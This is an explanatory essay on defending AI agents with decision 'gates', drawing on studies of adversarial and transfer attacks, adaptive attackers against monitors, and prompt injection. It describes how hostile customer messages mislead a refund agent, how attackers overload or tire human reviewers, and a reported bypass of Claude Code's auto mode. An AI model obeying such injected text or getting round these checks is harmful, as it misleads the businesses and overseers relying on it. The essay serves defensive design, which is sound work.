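A gate from a different model family than the model before it usually catches more ordinary mistakes, and attacks on the earlier model often transfer to it less well. Using a second supplier adds some expense and work, and both models may still receive the same hostile text. A stronger claim is that a gate can escape an attack entirely if it works on a completely different principle from the model before it. Two studies of image classifiers put a second model behind the first, but they differ in what the attacker knew.

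*Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System Based on a Secondary Classical Machine Learning Verification* (Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues, 2023) tested a system whose first model was ResNet-34, a neural network that sorted photographs into 100 categories. Four kinds of attack cut its accuracy from 77% to between 23% and 34%. Two other neural networks, VGG16 and DenseNet, did about as badly on the same altered images, although the researchers had built the attacks only for ResNet-34.

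One system used a random forest, an older kind of classifier in which many decision trees vote on the answer, to check the labels from the neural network ResNet-34. It accepted a label only if the label was among the forest's top choices, and otherwise treated the image as forged. Attacks on neural networks typically follow the network's gradient, which shows how the output changes as each pixel changes. A random forest has no gradient to follow, and the attacks on ResNet hardly affected the forest's accuracy.

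When only the forest's first choice was allowed, the system scored between 86.6 and 98.2 at telling attacked images from clean ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The attacker knew a detector existed but not what it was, and could inspect only ResNet. The researchers left testing against an attacker who knows about the forest to future work.

Those scores are also a weak measure of false alarms. The study's clean images were the ones on which an attack had failed, and three of the four attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time, so there were few clean images to test. The forest classifies photographs poorly, so it would probably reject many ordinary ones. Even with 22 guesses out of 100 labels, it included the right one only about 77% of the time. Detection scores at that more practical setting ranged from 74.2 to 94.2.

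Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) had already shown in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that attacks aimed at random forests can fool them. They used the structure of the trees, without any gradient, to calculate small changes to images of handwritten digits, and found both random forests and boosted trees, a related model, "extremely susceptible". So the forest behind ResNet may have looked strong mainly because nobody attacked it.

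An attacker may not need access to the forest, since they could train a substitute model without seeing it and design attacks against that. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tests a random forest with attacks made on a neural network, on the reasoning that models trained on similar data often divide up their inputs in similar ways.

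Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2024) tested an informed attacker in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*. Their system, Multi-Shield, compares the label from an ordinary image classifier with the label from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a written description. CLIP picks the best match from phrases such as "Picture of a parrot". The system returns the label if both models agree and abstains if they don't.

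The table shows three of the classifiers. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet has a thousand categories. In the figures, an abstention counts as a success under attack, since the system has avoided a wrong answer, but as an error on ordinary images.

| Classifier | Ordinary images: alone, with CLIP | Attacked: alone | Attacked with CLIP, attacker ignores it | Attacked with CLIP, attacker knows everything |
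|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no adversarial training | 94.8%, 92.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 88.7%, 87.0% | 66.8% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 75.1%, 67.1% | 27.0% | 89.4% | 32.5% |

When the attacker ignored CLIP, the second check protected a classifier that had misclassified every attacked image. But an attacker who could inspect both models got a wrong answer from the pair on almost 80% of images, and the pair abstained on only 0.4%. Protection fell less on some other datasets. For classifiers without adversarial training, protection against the informed attacker ranged from 17% to 74%, so having to fool two models made the attack harder.

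Multi-Shield also has less independent evidence than its use of text suggests. The phrases are the same for every picture, so all the information about a particular picture comes from its pixels, which both models read and the attacker controls. Similarly, a language-model gate that reads the same customer message as the upstream model gets its information about the case from text the attacker controls, no matter who made the gate.

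A different architecture is therefore worth having, but it isn't enough by itself. An attacker who knows that a company uses Jev falls between the two kinds of attacker in these studies, because a Jev account lets them test as many attacks on the gate as they like but doesn't show them its weights.

### Training the gate on attacks

Adversarial training did more against informed attackers than adding CLIP. In the table, the CIFAR-10 classifier with adversarial training withstood 66.8% of attacks on its own, while the one without it withstood 20.4% even with CLIP added. The five adversarially trained classifiers that Villani and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 withstood 52% to 67% of attacks alone, and adding CLIP raised these figures by only 1 to 6 percentage points. These classifiers were 1 to 9 points less accurate on ordinary images than the one without adversarial training.

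Tree-based models can also benefit from training against attacks. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened boosted trees by adding successful attacks to the training data at each step, without any loss of accuracy. In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) built resistance into how each tree grows, and reported accurate models that were nearly insensitive to attack on three public datasets. Preparing a model for attacks during training seems to matter more than whether it is a network or a forest.

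These image results probably overstate how well the method works, because the attacker could change each pixel only slightly and the training prepared the classifiers for that kind of change. A text attacker can rewrite the whole message. The best evidence for text comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which needed a very large set of synthetic examples to guard a narrow subject. A company can train an open model such as Kev-4B on its own attacks but can't retrain Jev.

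A trained gate can still be fooled by attacks that its training examples didn't cover. Whoever retrains a gate should run the whole test protocol again, with new adaptive attacks instead of the ones in the training set.

### When to ask for a second opinion

A decision model is better at some questions than others, so developers can pay for a more expensive second opinion only where it helps. Spring (2026), whose software lets Java programs call decision models, cites an independent study in which Jev came within three percentage points of a leading chat model, at less than 1% of its cost, on tasks where the input already contained what Jev needed. Jev fell behind when it had to work out the verdict, as in mathematics, code and logic, so those are good cases to send for a second opinion.

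If a stronger model costs 100 times as much as the gate but runs on only 2% of cases, it triples the average cost per case, which is still far cheaper than running the stronger model on every case.

Which cases go to a second model matters more than the price of sending them. If the gate's own score selects the cases, an attack that the gate confidently approves never gets a second opinion. It is safer to select them by facts that the attacker can't easily disguise, such as a large amount, a new recipient or an irreversible action. The second model should also be able to block what the gate approves. Letting it approve what the gate blocks needs more care, since this added misses in auto mode.

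The experimental evidence for this measure comes mostly from tests on ordinary errors. In Rajput and colleagues' tests, the stronger checker accepted far fewer wrong answers, but nobody was trying to fool it. A second checker may repeat the gate's mistake if it reads the same hostile text.

### Limits on retries and escalations

A limit on attempts reduces the attacker's chances most when each attempt has a moderate chance of success. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that, for their smaller model, allowing ten attempts instead of one would raise the attacker's success rate from 52% to 84% against marked text and from 21% to 38% against the detector. The calculation assumes that the attacker chooses the best kind of attack and that the attempts are independent.

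The limit has to apply across all of an attacker's accounts, which is difficult when new accounts are free. It also doesn't prevent attackers from practicing on another copy of the gate, and it will sometimes block an honest customer who mistyped an order number.

Escalations need their own limit because attacks can force them, as Sun and colleagues found, and because the people who review them become less reliable with repetition. Even a reviewer who consistently caught 90% of bad requests would have about a 65% chance of approving at least one bad request out of ten, and real reviewers may do worse. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but users who approve so many are unlikely to be reading them carefully.

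In a simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues let an attacker take complete control of an agent and send repeated requests to a reviewer who grew tired. With no other check, a severe action got through in every run. When the system allowed only one approval request per task, a severe action got through in 17% of runs, and with two requests it got through in 37%. A limit of one reduced completed honest tasks by about 4 percentage points, while a limit of two had almost no effect on them. The researchers assumed how reviewers behave instead of measuring it, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

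Once an account reaches its limit, further requests should wait or fail. If the system accepts them automatically, the limit becomes another way in.

The same applies when the gate times out, returns an error or gives a score in the uncertain range. For an outage, PromptQL advises saving the item and sending it to a person, and warns against letting it proceed without an answer. This is engineering judgment. If a system allows actions whenever the gate is unavailable, an attacker can overload the gate and then send the harmful request. If the system blocks actions instead, the same overload stops legitimate work. Accepting without a verdict may therefore be better for a task such as sorting newsletters, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

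### Judgment and authorization

A gate's score reflects whether an action looks right, while authorization determines whether the system allows that kind of action at all. A fraudster may fool a bank clerk, but if the clerk's login can't move more than $1,000 at a time, the bank can't lose more than that in one transfer.

Karo and ToxSec (2026) apply this distinction to Jev in *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security*. They recommend it as an inexpensive way to detect suspicious actions and select cases for review, but not as an authorization mechanism, because it can be confidently wrong and attackers have good reason to manipulate its input. Zeltser, in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, separates what an agent may do (its authority) from how independently it may do it (its autonomy). A probability is a reasonable basis for autonomy, but not for authority. For example, a high score can let an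 agent issue a small refund without human approval, but it shouldn't give the agent access to a different bank account.

In practice, ordinary program code sits between the agent and its tools and checks each action against fixed permissions. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, describes such a system in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026). The system may allow a read-only database query automatically, require approval for a change, and block a deletion. The agent never holds unrestricted credentials, so an attacker who persuades it gains little.

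Aljumaily and colleagues again provide the clearest experimental support. Their strictest rule set tied each permission to the user's task, so an agent asked to email one colleague couldn't email anyone else. Under this rule set, the two Qwen models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, and 1.3% and 7.7% of all attacks got through. The conditional false-accept rates were therefore about 2% and 9%.

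The quality of the rules made a large difference. Of 33 attack variants, a simple list of permitted tools would have let through 27, basic checks on the details of each action 18, more careful checks 6, and the task-based rules 1.

The task-based rules hardly hindered legitimate work. The larger model completed 99% of its tasks with or without them, and the smaller model improved from 50% to 71% because the rules also blocked its own mistakes. But the researchers wrote rules for 13 tasks they knew in advance. A real company will have tasks that nobody anticipated, so some rules will be missing. In a simulation where each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, average harm more than doubled.

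A good test record does not replace such rules. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher got past auto mode in three or four out of five runs, although Trajectory Labs had earlier recorded no successes in 720 fixed attempts against the same model. The researcher's samples were tiny, but the case shows that a new attack can succeed where fixed ones have failed.

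Fixed rules can't judge meaning. A rule can check that an agent sends a report to the right manager, but not that the report is true. In the experiment, all the attacks that got past the task-based rules aimed to make the agent write a false pressure reading into a report it was allowed to write. On the larger model, that attack succeeded in all 12 runs, and more rules about recipients or file names would not have helped.

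The rules and the gate can compensate for each other's weaknesses if an action needs approval from both. The rules limit the worst outcome, and the gate judges the actions they permit. A fooled gate can then approve a bad action, but only of a kind and size that the company has already decided it can tolerate. A person decides the cases that are too important to leave to the gate and depend too much on meaning for the rules to handle.

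### A refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refund requests, using a design that hides the customer's text and restricts actions. Nobody has tested this exact design. Both choices have some experimental support, but the amounts and limits are engineering judgment.

The agent reads the customer's message and fills in a form with an order number, an amount and one of five reasons. Code then checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the refund is no larger than the price paid, and that the money goes back to the original card. It also limits automatic refunds to two per customer per quarter and $2,000 per day across the whole shop.

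If the form passes, the gate receives it along with the order record and the refund policy, but not the customer's message or the agent's explanation. The gate scores only whether the policy allows the refund. Refunds of $50 or more go to a person whatever the score. Smaller refunds are paid automatically if the score is high enough, and otherwise go to a person.

The right threshold depends on the refund amount. Suppose a perfect reviewer costs $1 per case. By the same cost comparison as for the fraudulent payouts, the shop should pay a refund of A dollars automatically only if the chance that it is improper is below 1/A.

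The gate should be at least 90% sure that the policy allows a $10 refund, and almost 98% sure for a $45 refund. The shop has to check these probabilities against its own past refunds, because Jev was overconfident in Verne's banking test.

The design gives up some useful evidence. An order record can't show that headphones arrived broken, and the agent takes the reason on the form from the customer's message. So the gate can check only whether the policy allows a refund for such a claim, for example because the parcel arrived last week and the customer has made few claims before.

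Suppose a hostile message misleads the agent into proposing a $450 refund to a new card for a $45 item. In Microsoft's demonstration, the decision model has to judge a refund with the same inflated amount. Here, comparing the two amounts is enough to reject it, and the new card would fail a separate check. A subtler message might only get the agent to report a working $45 item as broken. The form is valid, the record looks ordinary, and the gate will probably approve the refund. The shop loses $45, but the customer could have got the same money by lying, so fooling the agent gained nothing extra.

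The gate can also be wrong by itself, perhaps because it misreads the policy on sale items. Even if it approved every request, the shop couldn't pay out more than $2,000 a day automatically. A smaller error would take longer to notice. Suppose 20% of approved refunds are improper, which costs the shop up to $400 a day. If the shop pays 40 refunds a day and a person checks two of them at random, the chance that ten checks over five days reveal at least one bad refund is

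1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

By then the shop may have lost $2,000. PromptQL also recommends sampling some confident answers for human review, because otherwise people see only the cases where the gate's confidence was low.

Finally, suppose an attacker tries to flood the review queue with 400 requests for large refunds, far more than the reviewers can read in a day. Each request needs a real order of at least $50, so the attacker must spend $20,000 or more, though they may get some of it back. The shop can also limit each customer to one open request. The gate's score can be used to sort the queue, with the most ordinary-looking requests first. If the attacker manipulates that score, some customers wait longer, but no money goes out without a person's approval.

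Honest customers may still wait for days, because these rules protect the shop's money better than its service. Raising the $50 limit to clear the backlog would help an attacker who has many $60 claims ready.
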